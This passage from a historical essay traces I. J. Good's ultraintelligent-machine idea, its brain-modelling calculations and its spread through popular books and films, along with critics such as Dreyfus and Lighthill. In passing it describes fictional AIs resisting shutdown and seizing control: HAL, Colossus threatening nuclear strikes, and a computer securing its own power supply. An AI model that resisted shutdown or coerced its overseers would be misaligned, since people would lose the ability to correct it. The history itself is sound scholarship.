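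Good also used the theory to describe meaning. He took the meaning of a statement to a particular person to be its tendency to change that person's later thoughts, through the subassemblies it left active. As a rough measure, he divided the probability that a given thought comes next if the person hears that the statement is true by the probability if the person hears that it is false, and took the logarithm. If someone planning a walk has a 40 per cent chance of next thinking about an umbrella on hearing that it is raining, and a 10 per cent chance on hearing that it is not, the ratio is 4 and the measure is log 4. The full meaning would cover every possible next thought, in every context. Good compared "true" with "false", rather than with hearing nothing, because a statement still means something to a person who already believes it, even though that person would hardly react to hearing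 it.

Good estimated the size of an assembly by analogy with a filing system for punched cards. A clerk gives each index term a random set of holes and punches the sets for all of a document's terms on one card. The cards can hold the greatest variety of patterns when the clerk punches about half the holes. With 20 terms to a card, each term then needs about one hole in 30, so an assembly would take up about a thirtieth of the cortex. He chose 20 because the game of twenty questions is reasonably fair, and admitted that the result was "not much better than a guess".

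Still, this figure helped him explain how the brain could handle overlapping clues without storing millions of millions of combinations. The neurons that several assemblies have in common can represent the combination. Two unrelated assemblies would share about one neuron in 900, or more than five million of the cortex's five billion. Six would share about seven neurons, and seven assemblies would usually share none. Good therefore put the limit at combinations of six or seven. He did not think this limit mattered much, because statisticians usually find they can ignore such complicated interactions.

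Good said the theory needed mathematical proof that a brain could hold a very large number of distinct assemblies. Papadimitriou and Vempala later proved a related result in *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons*. In their model, neurons connect at random, and repeated stimulation very probably produces a stable assembly even if the synapses change only a little. The proof shows that assemblies can form in such a network, but not that the brain thinks with them. In *A Calculus for Brain Computation* (2019), Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues based a programming language on Hebb's idea but still called it a hypothesis.

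### How much of the cortex can be active

Hebb's student P. M. Milner had pointed out that if neurons only excited one another, a single assembly would eventually fill the whole cortex. Good proposed that a control centre deep in the brain prevented this by dampening the cortex when it became too active, and that it stimulated the cortex when it became too quiet. He also tried to calculate how many inhibitory synapses, which stop a neuron from firing, each neuron could have.

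He assumed that neurons connect at random and that one active inhibitory synapse can silence a neuron, however many others excite it. Let b be the share of the cortex that is active and m the number of inhibitory synapses on each neuron. The chance that any one of these synapses is quiet is 1 − b, so the chance that all of them are quiet is (1 − b)ᵐ. Only neurons that escape inhibition can be active, and the control centre silences some of those, so

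b < (1 − b)ᵐ

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − b) is negative, gives

m < log b / log(1 − b)

Good used b = 1/15, twice his estimate for one assembly, which leaves room for subassemblies outside it. The formula then gives m < 2.708 / 0.0690, or about 39. With 39 inhibitory synapses, 6.8 per cent of neurons would escape inhibition, just above the 6.7 per cent that must be active. An online transcription of the paper gives m < 52, but with 52 synapses only 2.8 per cent would escape. The error may be Good's own or the transcriber's.

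The error does not affect Good's next step. He noticed that the cortex has about 2³² neurons, roughly the number that 32 rounds of cell division would produce. He suggested that each neuron might gain one inhibitory synapse per round, 31 in all, which is below either limit. But in the 1958 lecture he had used the same coincidence to explain the number of dendrites on a neuron. The coincidence is weak evidence for either explanation because it fits two different features of the brain. Good called the whole calculation much more speculative than the subassembly theory.

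### The machine itself

Good gave no detailed design, but he suggested experiments with a very large artificial neural network measuring 50 × 10,000 × 10,000 neurons. Its five billion neurons would be about as many as the cortex has, in a similarly thin sheet. Researchers would try smaller networks first. He also thought that money could make up for poor design, so that a carelessly designed machine with ten million million parts might do as well as a good one with a thousand million.

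Good thought the machine would probably have to be ultraparallel, with a very large number of parts working at once. Even if electronic parts were a million times faster than neurons, as he expected, one part could do the work of only a million neurons, or a five-thousandth of the cortex. He was not certain, because a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain.

Connecting so many parts would be difficult, so Good suggested using radio. Each artificial neuron would have a tiny transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would strengthen the connection. Reinforcement, or reward, would improve the tuning. In his description of learning, each connection has a few possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up a step when it is used successfully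 and down a step when it is not used. Good thought that if every use changed the strength, the connections would change too fast for the machine to be useful.

People would teach the machine much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. Good thought teaching would be easier if it could see, touch and move artificial limbs. It would need a good command of ordinary language so that its teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher. He did not think designers had to solve every problem about meaning first, because the network could learn meanings as children do. He still expected most of the difficulty to come before language, but he now thought it lay in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, where he had earlier thought it lay in building one as intelligent as a lizard.

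The network would also control an ordinary computer for calculation and formal reasoning, and a large but fairly slow information-retrieval system. Good thought these would add little to the total cost. The machine could also film everything that happened to it, which would give it perfect recall. He suggested that it might need rest, since sleep might help the brain organize the day's memories.

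### Comparison with the systems of 2025 and 2026

Good called his conclusions mainly opinions, but he was surer of some than of others. The table compares his proposals with today's leading AI systems. Most of these systems are built around large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text.

| Good's proposal | How sure he was | Systems of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large artificial neural network | Likely, but not certain | Yes |
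| Ultraparallel working | Fairly probable | Yes, using chips that do many calculations at once |
| Command of ordinary language | Sure it was needed | Yes |
| Ordinary computer and retrieval system | Sure it would have them | Often, as tools that the model can use |
| Teaching by reinforcement | Sure it would be part of the teaching | Partly, after much longer training on text |
| Robot body | A helpful addition | Usually not |
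| Radio links between neurons | A suggestion | No |
| Subassemblies | A promising approach | Not a deliberate part of the design |

Good's design resembles today's language models mostly in its main parts, and the training is very different. Developers train a language model mainly by making it predict the next piece of a text, calculating how each connection contributed to the error, and adjusting all the connections slightly. Good did not propose this method, and he did not expect the machine to learn mainly by reading vast amounts of text. Today's networks are simulated on digital chips, whereas he imagined a network of physical artificial neurons with a separate computer attached.

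In a less prominent idea that is closer to current practice, Good suggested representing each index term and each document as a list of numbers, and judging how relevant a term was to a document by how closely their lists matched. He thought this would take far too much calculation. Many search systems now do something similar, using lists of numbers that a neural network produces. The resemblance does not show that he influenced them, since other people, including Rosenblatt, were already working on neural networks when he wrote.

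Good also thought it would be very wasteful to have only a small part of the machine active at any time. In his design, each idle neuron would have been an idle piece of equipment. Some large language models now use only a small part of their network for each piece of text, to save computing. Their unused connections are numbers in memory, so the chips can work on something else in the meantime.

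## How popular science books and films spread the idea, 1962 to 1984

Good explained his machine mainly to engineers and statisticians, and few of them replied. Over the next twenty years, many other people came across the idea in magazines, paperbacks, films and television series. The writers who popularized it left out the theory of memory and made a shorter argument. They said that computers were quickly growing more powerful, and that the microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, was making that power cheap. Once a machine had as much power as a brain, they argued, somebody would work out how to make it think, and it would then improve itself.

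Writers in the 1960s spent most of their effort persuading readers that a machine could think at all. Writers could make the point about cheapness only after the chips of the 1970s appeared.

### Clarke, Kubrick and the 1960s

*Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) appeared in *Fortune* before Good's long paper came out. Burck reminded readers of the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines, which all play on an old fear that human cleverness will go too far. He thought the computer was the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence in themselves.

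Good had already tried to reach general readers himself. With A. J. Mayne and the biologist John Maynard Smith, he edited the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates: An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*, in which he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. The book's best-known essay is by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who suggested that an observer's consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement. Scientists could speculate freely in such a book, but readers could also enjoy a forecast without deciding whether they believed it. Good meant his own chapter seriously, but the subtitle he had chosen gave readers an excuse not to take it that way.

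The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had a much larger audience. His *Profiles of the Future*, also from 1962, is a book of essays on what technology might achieve. It includes the rule now known as Clarke's first law, which states that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. The rule supports all bold forecasts equally, not just those about thinking machines. In the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke argued that tools had turned apes into humans and that thinking machines would in turn replace humans.

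Clarke took up the subject again, this time mentioning Good, in "The Mind of the Machine", an essay in the December 1968 issue of *Playboy*. He began by saying that everybody already knows one thinking machine, the brain. Even if the brain differs in some basic way from other devices, he argued, machines might still do what it does and do it better, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds though they are made of quite different materials. He expected that when a computer became world chess champion, sceptics would say that chess had never involved real thinking.

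Clarke was realistic about what computers could do in 1968. He described a chess match then under way between computers in California and Moscow, with both sides playing badly. He also thought that nobody was near building a machine that could pass Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teleprinter and tries to decide whether the other party is human. He quoted Oliver Selfridge, one of Good's editorial consultants in 1962, who said that only a "rabid fringe" believed computers were already thinking. Clarke answered that the fringe would be right in the long run.

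Clarke then turned to Marvin Minsky, another of Good's consultants, who thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Minsky also left open whether people could keep control of such machines, or would want to. Clarke remarked in 1968 that hardly any study of computers and society had faced this point, and he partly blamed jokes about stupid computers that sent out bills for a billion dollars or threatened to sue over a debt of zero. He thought these endless stories gave people a false sense of security and seldom mentioned that programmers had caused nearly all the mistakes.

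Clarke described the intelligence explosion as a "chain reaction". Once machines became intelligent, they would improve themselves, and ultraintelligent machines would replace merely intelligent ones within very few computer generations, each perhaps only a few months long. Good had said in 1959 that there would be very little time between the two, but he had not estimated it in months.

Much of the essay describes life after the machines arrive. Clarke expected nearly all paid work to disappear by the late twenty-first century, so governments would have to plan for "full unemployment". The world's population might fall to a million, many of them nomads, while the machines pursued their own culture under the sea or in orbit. He compared these people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who live prosperously within a larger society whose technology they mostly refuse. The Amish prosper because their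 neighbours leave them alone, but Clarke gave no reason to expect machines to do the same. He ended with a Fredric Brown short story in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God, and it answers "Now there is" after making sure that nobody can cut off its power.

Cinema audiences had seen a dangerous computer earlier that year in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with Clarke. According to New Left Review, Good advised Kubrick on the character of HAL 9000, the computer that runs the film's spaceship. Minsky also advised the film-makers, so it is hard to tell how much of HAL came from Good. In the novel that Clarke wrote alongside the film, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks automatically, which leads to HAL. This resembles Good's real proposal for a network that learns, and Clarke's readers were probably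 the largest group ever to come across it.

HAL is not an ultraintelligent machine, however. It talks, plays chess and reads lips, but it never designs a better computer, and the last surviving astronaut outwits it and shuts it down. Kubrick and Clarke dramatized Good's docility condition by showing a machine that stops being docile. Someone who knew Good's idea only from the film would have learned that intelligent computers are dangerous but that a brave person can stop one.

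*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is closer to Good's argument. Colossus, an American defence computer, links up with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to use nuclear missiles against anyone who interferes. It then demands a larger machine, built to its own plans. Good had hoped for a merger of this kind, but in the film the merged machine becomes a tyrant.

By then, journalists were seeing real machines. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described visiting a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that looked to him like an ice-cream van in need of paint. When a young scientist introduced it as the first electronic person, Darrach first thought he must be joking, but found no twinkle in his eye. This suggests that specialists took intelligent machines more seriously than the public was ready to.

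Writers also needed to reach English-speaking readers. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem considered the distant future of machine intelligence in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the book went almost unnoticed and had no complete English translation until 2014.

### Christopher Evans and *The Mighty Micro*

The psychologist Christopher Evans linked the ultraintelligent machine to the microprocessor for a general audience in *The Mighty Micro*, published in Britain in 1979 and in the United States as *The Micro Millennium*. His background made him hard to dismiss as a crank. According to the biographical article *Christopher Evans (computer scientist)*, he worked in the computer science division of Britain's National Physical Laboratory from 1964 until his death. He recorded interviews with computer pioneers such as Konrad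 Zuse and Grace Hopper. He also wrote a book about Scientology and other pseudoscience, and an American committee that investigated claims of the paranormal made him a fellow.

Evans's argument started from the steam engine. As Jack Shafer summarized it in Reason's *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, steam gave people cheap, portable power that multiplied their muscles, and the microprocessor would do the same for their brains. Ashby had made a similar comparison between muscle and mind in 1956, but Evans, unlike Ashby, could point to products that anybody could buy, such as calculators, digital watches and video games. He thought the chips were so cheap that no industry could safely ignore them, and that the change was unstoppable. In the television series, he warned that countries which held back would end up like those that had missed the Industrial Revolution.

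This is a strong argument for the spread of computers but a weaker one for machine intelligence, because the chips of 1979 did only what somebody could define exactly. Shafer included this limit in his summary, writing that a microprocessor could take over any task that people could define exactly and that needed no human judgment. Cheaper chips would perform more such tasks, but a lower price would not give them judgment.

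Evans dated his main predictions. Dunham (2017), in *The Mighty Micro*, a blog post by a reader who had followed Evans at the time, lists four for the year 2000: the printed word would be virtually obsolete, computers would begin to replace schools and teachers, coins and banknotes would almost have vanished, and artificial intelligence would have made dramatic advances. Evans allowed that the changes might come sooner or take a decade or so longer, but he had no doubt that they would come. Dunham places the ultraintelligent machine, far more powerful than people, further off, arriving "eventually". Good, by contrast, gave a deadline for the ultraintelligent machine and said comparatively little about the future of ordinary computers.

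Evans also suggested that the explosion might stop itself. *In love with a computer*, Naylor Hillary's review of the paperback for *The Press* of Christchurch, reported that Evans asked whether superintelligent computers might find great intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit their own development. Good's reply about a reluctant machine improving itself bit by bit does not answer this, since a machine that suffered from its own intelligence would have a reason to refuse even a small improvement. But every such machine would have to feel this way to prevent the explosion, because one contented machine would be enough to start it.

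Evans wrote and presented a six-part television series based on the book, which the ITV network showed between October and December 1979. He was dying of cancer while he filmed it, and he died on 10 October, aged 48, about three weeks before the first programme. *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* (D'Addario, 2013) describes the programmes, which covered subjects from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculating machine to cash dispensers. The fourth included a prototype that looks like a modern electronic book reader. The producer, Lawrence Moore, completed the last programme, "All Our Tomorrows", with four guests. One of them was I. J. Good, who had coined the phrase "ultraintelligent machine" and spoke on the programme about the future of computers, fourteen years after his paper.

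The table sets Evans's predictions, as Dunham and Centre for Computing History's *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)* give them, beside what happened.

| Evans's prediction | By 2000 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed word virtually obsolete by 2000 | No | Partly: much reading has moved to screens, but publishers still print books in large numbers |
| Computers begin to replace teachers by 2000 | No | No: schools are full of computers, and teachers still run the lessons |
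| Notes and coins almost gone by 2000 | No | Partly: people make most payments electronically in many countries |
| Dramatic advances in artificial intelligence by 2000 | Partly: a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 | Yes: programs converse, translate and write software |
| Ultraintelligent machines, eventually | None | None that people generally accept as meeting Good's definition |
| A library in the space of one book by 2001 | Yes | Yes |
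| Self-driving, collision-proof cars | Experiments only | Driverless taxis in some cities, but not collision-proof |
| Robotic lawn mowers | On sale | Common |
| Watch that monitors heart and blood pressure | On sale, but unusual | Common for the heart, less so for blood pressure |
| Flourishing computer-games industry | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-hour week and retirement at fifty | No | No |
| Fall of communism | Mostly: the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 | Communist parties still govern China and a few other countries |
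| More work from home, emptier cities | Little home working | Home working common, cities still full |

Evans's predictions were most accurate for devices that a company could make and sell without anyone's permission, and least accurate where institutions would have had to give something up. Dunham argues that computers might well have allowed shorter working hours, but employers and governments never offered them. The prediction about artificial intelligence is the hardest to judge because "dramatic" is too vague to test. Someone who counted chess as dramatic would say the prediction had come true by 2000, while someone who expected a machine to hold a sensible conversation would not, even with the extra decade Evans allowed himself.

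Evans was right about the chip but wrong about much of what people would do with it. Dunham noted that Evans did not foresee the internet and expected people to communicate electronically through the family television set. D'Addario thought the series was naive to suppose that theft would end with paper money and that powerful technology would make war unappealing.

### Other forecasts from the age of the chip

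Several of Evans's contemporaries did put dates on human-level machines. The astronomer Robert Jastrow, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote the essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* for *Time* in the late 1970s. He reckoned that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, and that silicon would begin to match the human brain's reasoning power in the 1990s. He also believed that computers could have motives, and wrote that Arthur Samuel's draughts programs learned slowly until Samuel gave them "the will to win". But Samuel had made them look more moves ahead when they were losing, which improves a program's play whether or not it has motives.

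In the second half of the Time essay, Jastrow expected "ultra-intelligent machines" to work in partnership with the best human minds, and then a new and more intelligent species to arise, probably made of silicon. Judging by the history of life, he thought this would take about a million years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his own growth rate for computers. At tenfold every eight years, a computer that matched the brain in 1995 would be a thousand times more powerful by 2019. Jastrow used the growth of computing to predict when machines would reach human level, but the pace of evolution to predict what came after, so his readers learned of Good's machine but not of the intelligence explosion Good expected to follow.

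Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Stanford, made the most careful version of the argument from computing power. In 1976, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had admitted that human performance in most areas seemed as elusive as ever. Two years later, Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, calculated how far computers still had to go. He measured power by the number of different states a machine can reach in a given time. He took the brain to have 40 billion neurons, each able to change state 1,000 times a second, which gives

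40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁻³ seconds = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

He estimated the power of the PDP-10, a computer many researchers used, at about 10⁷ bits per second. By his figures, the brain was about four million times as powerful, which he rounded to a million.

Moravec checked the result against vision. The retina performs simple operations such as finding edges, and he estimated that the part of the brain that handles sight does the equivalent of 10,000 of these a second. A computer program took two minutes for each one, or 30 an hour. Moravec converted 10,000 a second into 3 million an hour and concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow. The correct conversion is 36 million an hour, which makes them 1.2 million times too slow. Since sight takes up about a tenth of the brain, the gap for the whole brain becomes 12 million instead of one million. The error changes his forecast little,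 because he believed that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, so a gap 12 times as wide would take only about five more years to close.

Good had no such falling cost to rely on. Moravec worked out that 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers, at ten million dollars each, should together be as intelligent as a person if they had the right program. They would cost 100 billion dollars, the same amount Good had calculated for a simulated brain in 1965. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than 280 million. Moravec called his own figure "an offer easily refused", but expected the price to fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, to ten million dollars. On his curve, the cost would have come within Good's 280 million by about 1991. At Jastrow's slower rate of growth, it would have taken until about 1998. Inflation since 1965 would bring both dates forward a little. Either way,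 the chip seemed to make the cost manageable before Good's deadline.

The "right program" was the weak point, and Moravec said that researchers disagreed about how long it would take to write. He estimated the time by analogy with evolution, which had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, a similar time to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million years to reach human beings. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so another thirty years would give "truly smart machines by 2010". But this forecast depends on which milestones Moravec chose, and two equal intervals are weak evidence for a third. Good had also appealed to evolution, in 1962, but concluded that the early stages were the hard ones.

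Moravec accepted the intelligence explosion in full. He expected large numbers of cheap machines to work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software, making each generation smarter and cheaper than the last. He argued that nobody would stop this, because if the United States halted its technology, it would lose to the Soviet armed forces or to its trading partners. Twenty years later, Good gave international competition as his reason for pessimism. Moravec was much more cheerful because he thought people could join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, about a hundred neurons at a time, until the mind had moved into a machine.

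Forecasts also came from the computer industry. The Guardian's *Cornflakes by computer down on the farm* reported on a conference of scientists and science fiction writers in the south of France, where Earl Joseph, the official futurist of the computer company Sperry-Univac, upstaged the novelists. *The Press* of Christchurch, which had printed Butler's letter about machines in 1863, reprinted the article in August 1979. Joseph predicted driverless, uncrushable cars by 1985, an office in the pocket by 1990, and before 2000 an automatic farm that would produce cornflakes already in their packets. By 2010, he said, one tiny chip would rival the power of the human brain.

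Joseph told his listeners to add "three to 15 years" because too few people had the skills to write the software, which would put the chip between 2013 and 2025. The academics at the conference objected to his vision of a world without work. Frank George, a professor of cybernetics at Brunel University, feared totalitarianism, and the bioengineer Heinz Wolff thought that people were exaggerating the pace of social change. The reporter did not quote either of them as doubting the chip.

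The British inventor Clive Sinclair, who made pocket calculators and cheap home computers, was the most certain of all. In *Predictions on our computerized future*, published in the American magazine *Creative Computing*, Sinclair (1984) wrote that within ten or twenty years engineers could assemble a machine as complex as the brain, with its ten thousand million cells and perhaps a thousand connections to each. He granted that making it intelligent might then take a long time, but he thought it certain that silicon machines would surpass people in "decades, not centuries" and would then be able to design themselves. He wrote that some people would try to stop this and would fail. He also predicted a new golden age in which people would live like the free citizens of ancient Athens, with machines in place of slaves, but he did not explain why machines that had surpassed people would serve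 them.

### What became of Good's conditions

Good had qualified his forecast with a probability and a condition of docility. The table shows what the popular writers put in their place.

| Writer | When | How sure | What would keep the machine in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Before 2000 | More probable than not | The machine's own advice, if it is docile |
| Clarke, 1968 | Perhaps within the lives of many people then living | Sure | Nothing, but the machines would mostly leave people alone |
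| Jastrow, late 1970s | 1990s | Sure | Its need for human help, for a while |
| Moravec, 1978 | By 2010 | Fairly sure | Nothing, so people should join the machines |
| Evans, 1979 | "Eventually" | Unsure only of the pace | Perhaps the machine's own wish to stop |
| Sinclair, 1984 | Within decades | Certain | Nothing |

None of the popular writers kept Good's probability. Moravec's "ought to" comes closest, but he did not say how likely the machine was. Good warned readers that it might not arrive by 2000. Sinclair gave no such warning, so his readers would have had more reason to feel misled when the machines were late.

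Clarke, writing in Playboy, quoted Good without the docility condition: "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make." Good had included the condition near the start of his 1965 paper but left it out when he repeated the claim in the conclusions. The essay *Technological Singularity* includes both passages. Clarke may therefore have quoted Good's shorter version rather than removed the condition himself.

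Clarke also warned of the danger. Just before that quotation, he gave another remark by Good, that building the machine would be playing with fire, as people had done before to keep other animals at bay. Clarke pointed out that next time people might be the other animals. His readers therefore got the warning without the condition or Good's suggestion that the machine itself could provide the remedy.

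Clarke also softened the claim about survival that opens Good's 1965 paper. He said that civilization's survival "may depend" on the machine, six years before Lukasiewicz used the same two words.

Popular accounts distorted the definition most. Joseph's chip only had to rival the brain in raw power, not surpass anybody. On the cover of Evans's American paperback, the publishers promised "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems", as Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)* shows, in a list that also included talking dolls and robots to cut the lawn. "Ultra-informed" describes how much information a machine holds, not how intelligent it is. The same cover text places the year 2000 "17 years from now", although Gizmodo dates the edition to 1981, so the publishers may have miscounted or expected to sell copies in 1983.

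### Reviews, readers and belief

Publishers evidently expected *The Mighty Micro* to sell. Gollancz published the hardback in 1979, and Coronet followed in 1980 with a revised paperback, which Robin Webster updated after Evans's death. Viking published the book in the United States, where a cheap paperback followed at $3.50. In New Zealand, Hillary found that the revised edition was already becoming out of date, but he recommended it as a starting point. He called the closing chapters "heady stuff for common room debates", a friendly description that treats the ultraintelligent machine as a subject for clever conversation.

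Shafer's review of the book in *Reason*, an American magazine that favours free markets, did not mention ultraintelligent machines, but hoped that microprocessors would help to shrink the state. Author Wars' *The Mighty Micro* records that John Sladek, who wrote comic novels about robots, reviewed the book for the science fiction journal *Foundation* in October 1980.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave Jastrow's book *The Enchanted Loom* a more searching review in The New York Review of Books in April 1982. He rejected its picture of evolution as a steady climb towards intelligence, pointing out that most multicellular animals are insects, which have done well without becoming cleverer. He also objected that computers do not breed, so the history of life is no sure guide to the future of technology. This objection applies equally to Moravec's steps of 300 million years. Although he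 rejected this argument, Gould found Jastrow's forecast about computers "conceivably correct in outline". He thought that a large enough increase in circuits might produce something new in kind, as water boils only when it reaches a certain temperature.

*Time* published both sides. Its later essay *The Mind in the Machine* observed that computer scientists were working hard to assure everybody that no machine could be as intelligent as its makers, and agreed with them. In the trade paper *MicroScope*, by contrast, Tebbutt (1984) told computer dealers that many leading experts thought truly artificial intelligence was "just around the corner", and that people could easily lose control of it.

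Sales and viewing figures would show how many people met the idea, but not how many believed it. One believer, Dunham, was halfway through a psychology degree when he came across Evans. He believed much of what he read, concluded that most ways of earning a living were in danger, and trained to combine psychology with computing. However, he changed his career because of the forecasts about work, which someone could act on without expecting an ultraintelligent machine. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, asserted that the idea of steady progress towards human-like computers was by then established in the public mind, but offered no survey to support this.

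The cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins (1988) wrote in *Mental Processes*, a piece for the *London Review of Books*, that the computer had been "something of a joke" twenty years before, at least to people who were proud of being bad at mathematics. In the few years before he wrote, he thought, it had become a threat to economic stability and even to human dignity. He asked whether "the Ultra-Intelligent Machine" was about to displace people, and used the phrase without explaining it or naming Good, as though his readers would know it. He remembered the computer going from joke to threat, the reverse of the usual story. But he was one scientist writing for a literary magazine, and he was describing attitudes to computers in general, and most computers were nowhere near intelligent in 1968 or 1988.

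## The critics' case against thinking machines

Longuet-Higgins knew the case against thinking machines well before 1988. In 1973 he sided with the critics in Britain's biggest dispute on the subject, over a report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Lighthill thought researchers were nowhere near a general-purpose intelligence. Other critics argued that such a machine would be a waste of money, that people should not want one, or that it would only appear to think. A person could accept one of these objections and reject the rest, since a machine might be beyond present methods and still be worth having.

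### Would it be worth the money?

Bowden joked on television in 1962 that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. His joke had an economic argument behind it. A machine no cleverer than a person can do only a person's work, and employing a person costs far less. Good's simulated brain would have cost 100 billion dollars. If an able engineer cost an employer a million dollars over a career, the same money would pay for 100,000 engineers.

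Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, and said that a speaker at a recent IEEE meeting had made much the same point as Bowden. But he took such remarks to show that even highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

Good did not explain his reply that doubling the cost would probably be enough to produce an ultraintelligent machine. The closest he came to giving a reason was the 1962 argument that a small extra percentage would turn an ordinary baby into Newton. But an ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass Newton, and comparing one human brain with another can't show what that would cost. Good's own paper also contains an awkward example. He cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, tripling the number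 of parts is not enough, and the extra parts must also be organized in the right way.

The guess makes little difference to whether the machine is worth its price. Good valued the machine at a megakeynes, 2.8 million times the price of his simulated brain. Anyone who accepted that valuation, and expected the machine to be beneficial, would still find it a bargain at a thousand times the price of a brain. The factor of two matters more for raising the money, because Good expected to get no more than 280 million dollars.

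A better answer to Bowden, which Good did not give, is that a machine of ordinary intelligence could be worth more than an ordinary person. Once it had learned a trade, engineers could copy what it had learned into other machines, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. It might also think much faster. Bowden's objection was sound at 1962 prices, but it would not hold indefinitely, because machines were getting cheaper. At the rate Moravec later assumed, tenfold every five years, a brain that cost 100 billion dollars would cost one million after 25 years, as much as the engineer in the example.

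### Dreyfus on the limits of programs

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought researchers were approaching intelligence in the wrong way. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US Air Force. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert as a consultant to evaluate a research programme led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote programs that solved problems by manipulating symbols. Hubert concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself.

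RAND issued his findings in December 1965, the year of Good's long paper. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, named three things that people do and that programs leave out:

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things in the background. A chess player notices that one side of the board looks weak without examining every piece.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what does not.
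- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to take a meaning from the context without first ruling out all the others.

Dreyfus agreed that people could program activities that do not need these abilities, such as learning by simple association or playing noughts and crosses, but high-level chess and the use of ordinary language do need them. He thought that researchers had mistaken this difference in kind for a difference in complexity, and so had expected their early successes to continue. He concluded that further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

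Good was already proposing to copy that prototype. In his theory, subassemblies left over from earlier thoughts influence the next thought without the person noticing, which is something like fringe consciousness. His listener who treats both "bark" and "park" as possible is tolerating ambiguity. Storing the meaning of a text and dropping its wording is a crude way to separate what matters from what doesn't. The argument against Newell and Simon's programs therefore does not apply to a machine of Good's kind, although nobody knows whether these mechanisms would have worked, because Good never built the machine.

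In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus rejected researchers' assumptions that the mind works by following formal rules, that people can write down all knowledge in such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts that a computer could store one by one. He also argued that human intelligence depends on having a body. This version of his critique applies more directly to Good, who defined reasoning as logic plus probability and thought that a robot body would be useful but not essential. But Good's network would have learned most of its knowledge, so nobody would have had to write it down.

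Newell and Simon vigorously criticized Dreyfus's 1965 paper. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its chapter "Liars?" discusses whether Simon had concealed difficulties and exaggerated how close his predictions had come to being true. The chapter also covers the *pons asinorum*, the theorem that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, whose machine proof Good admired. Much of this quarrel was about Simon's honesty and judgment, which had no bearing on Good's argument.

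Dreyfus's views on method have held up well, but his views on hardware have not. He saw stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that systems based on neural networks had surpassed people in all of these except problem solving, where the gap has since narrowed. These systems learn, as Dreyfus might have expected, but they run on digital computers, which he thought would not be enough. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus divided the field's history into a school that manipulated symbols and one that simulated neurons. Good's proposed machine belonged mainly to the second school, though he wanted an ordinary computer attached to it.

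### The Lighthill report

The Lighthill report began when British researchers asked the Science Research Council, which funded university science, for more support. The group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill was an authority on the flow of fluids and had never worked on artificial intelligence. He spent two months on the report, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that he charged for 39 full days, at £12.60 a day. Lighthill listed 51 people whose writings or comments had helped him, including Good.

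Lighthill finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it with replies the next year. He sorted the research into three categories (the text is reproduced in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*).

| Category | What it covered | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, advanced automation | Reading print, translation, proving theorems, assembling products | Worthwhile, with less progress than people had hoped |
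| B, building robots | Machines and programs that imitate human abilities without doing useful work, meant as a bridge between A and C | Very disappointing |
| C, computer studies of the nervous system | Models to test theories in psychology and biology | Worthwhile, with less progress than people had hoped |

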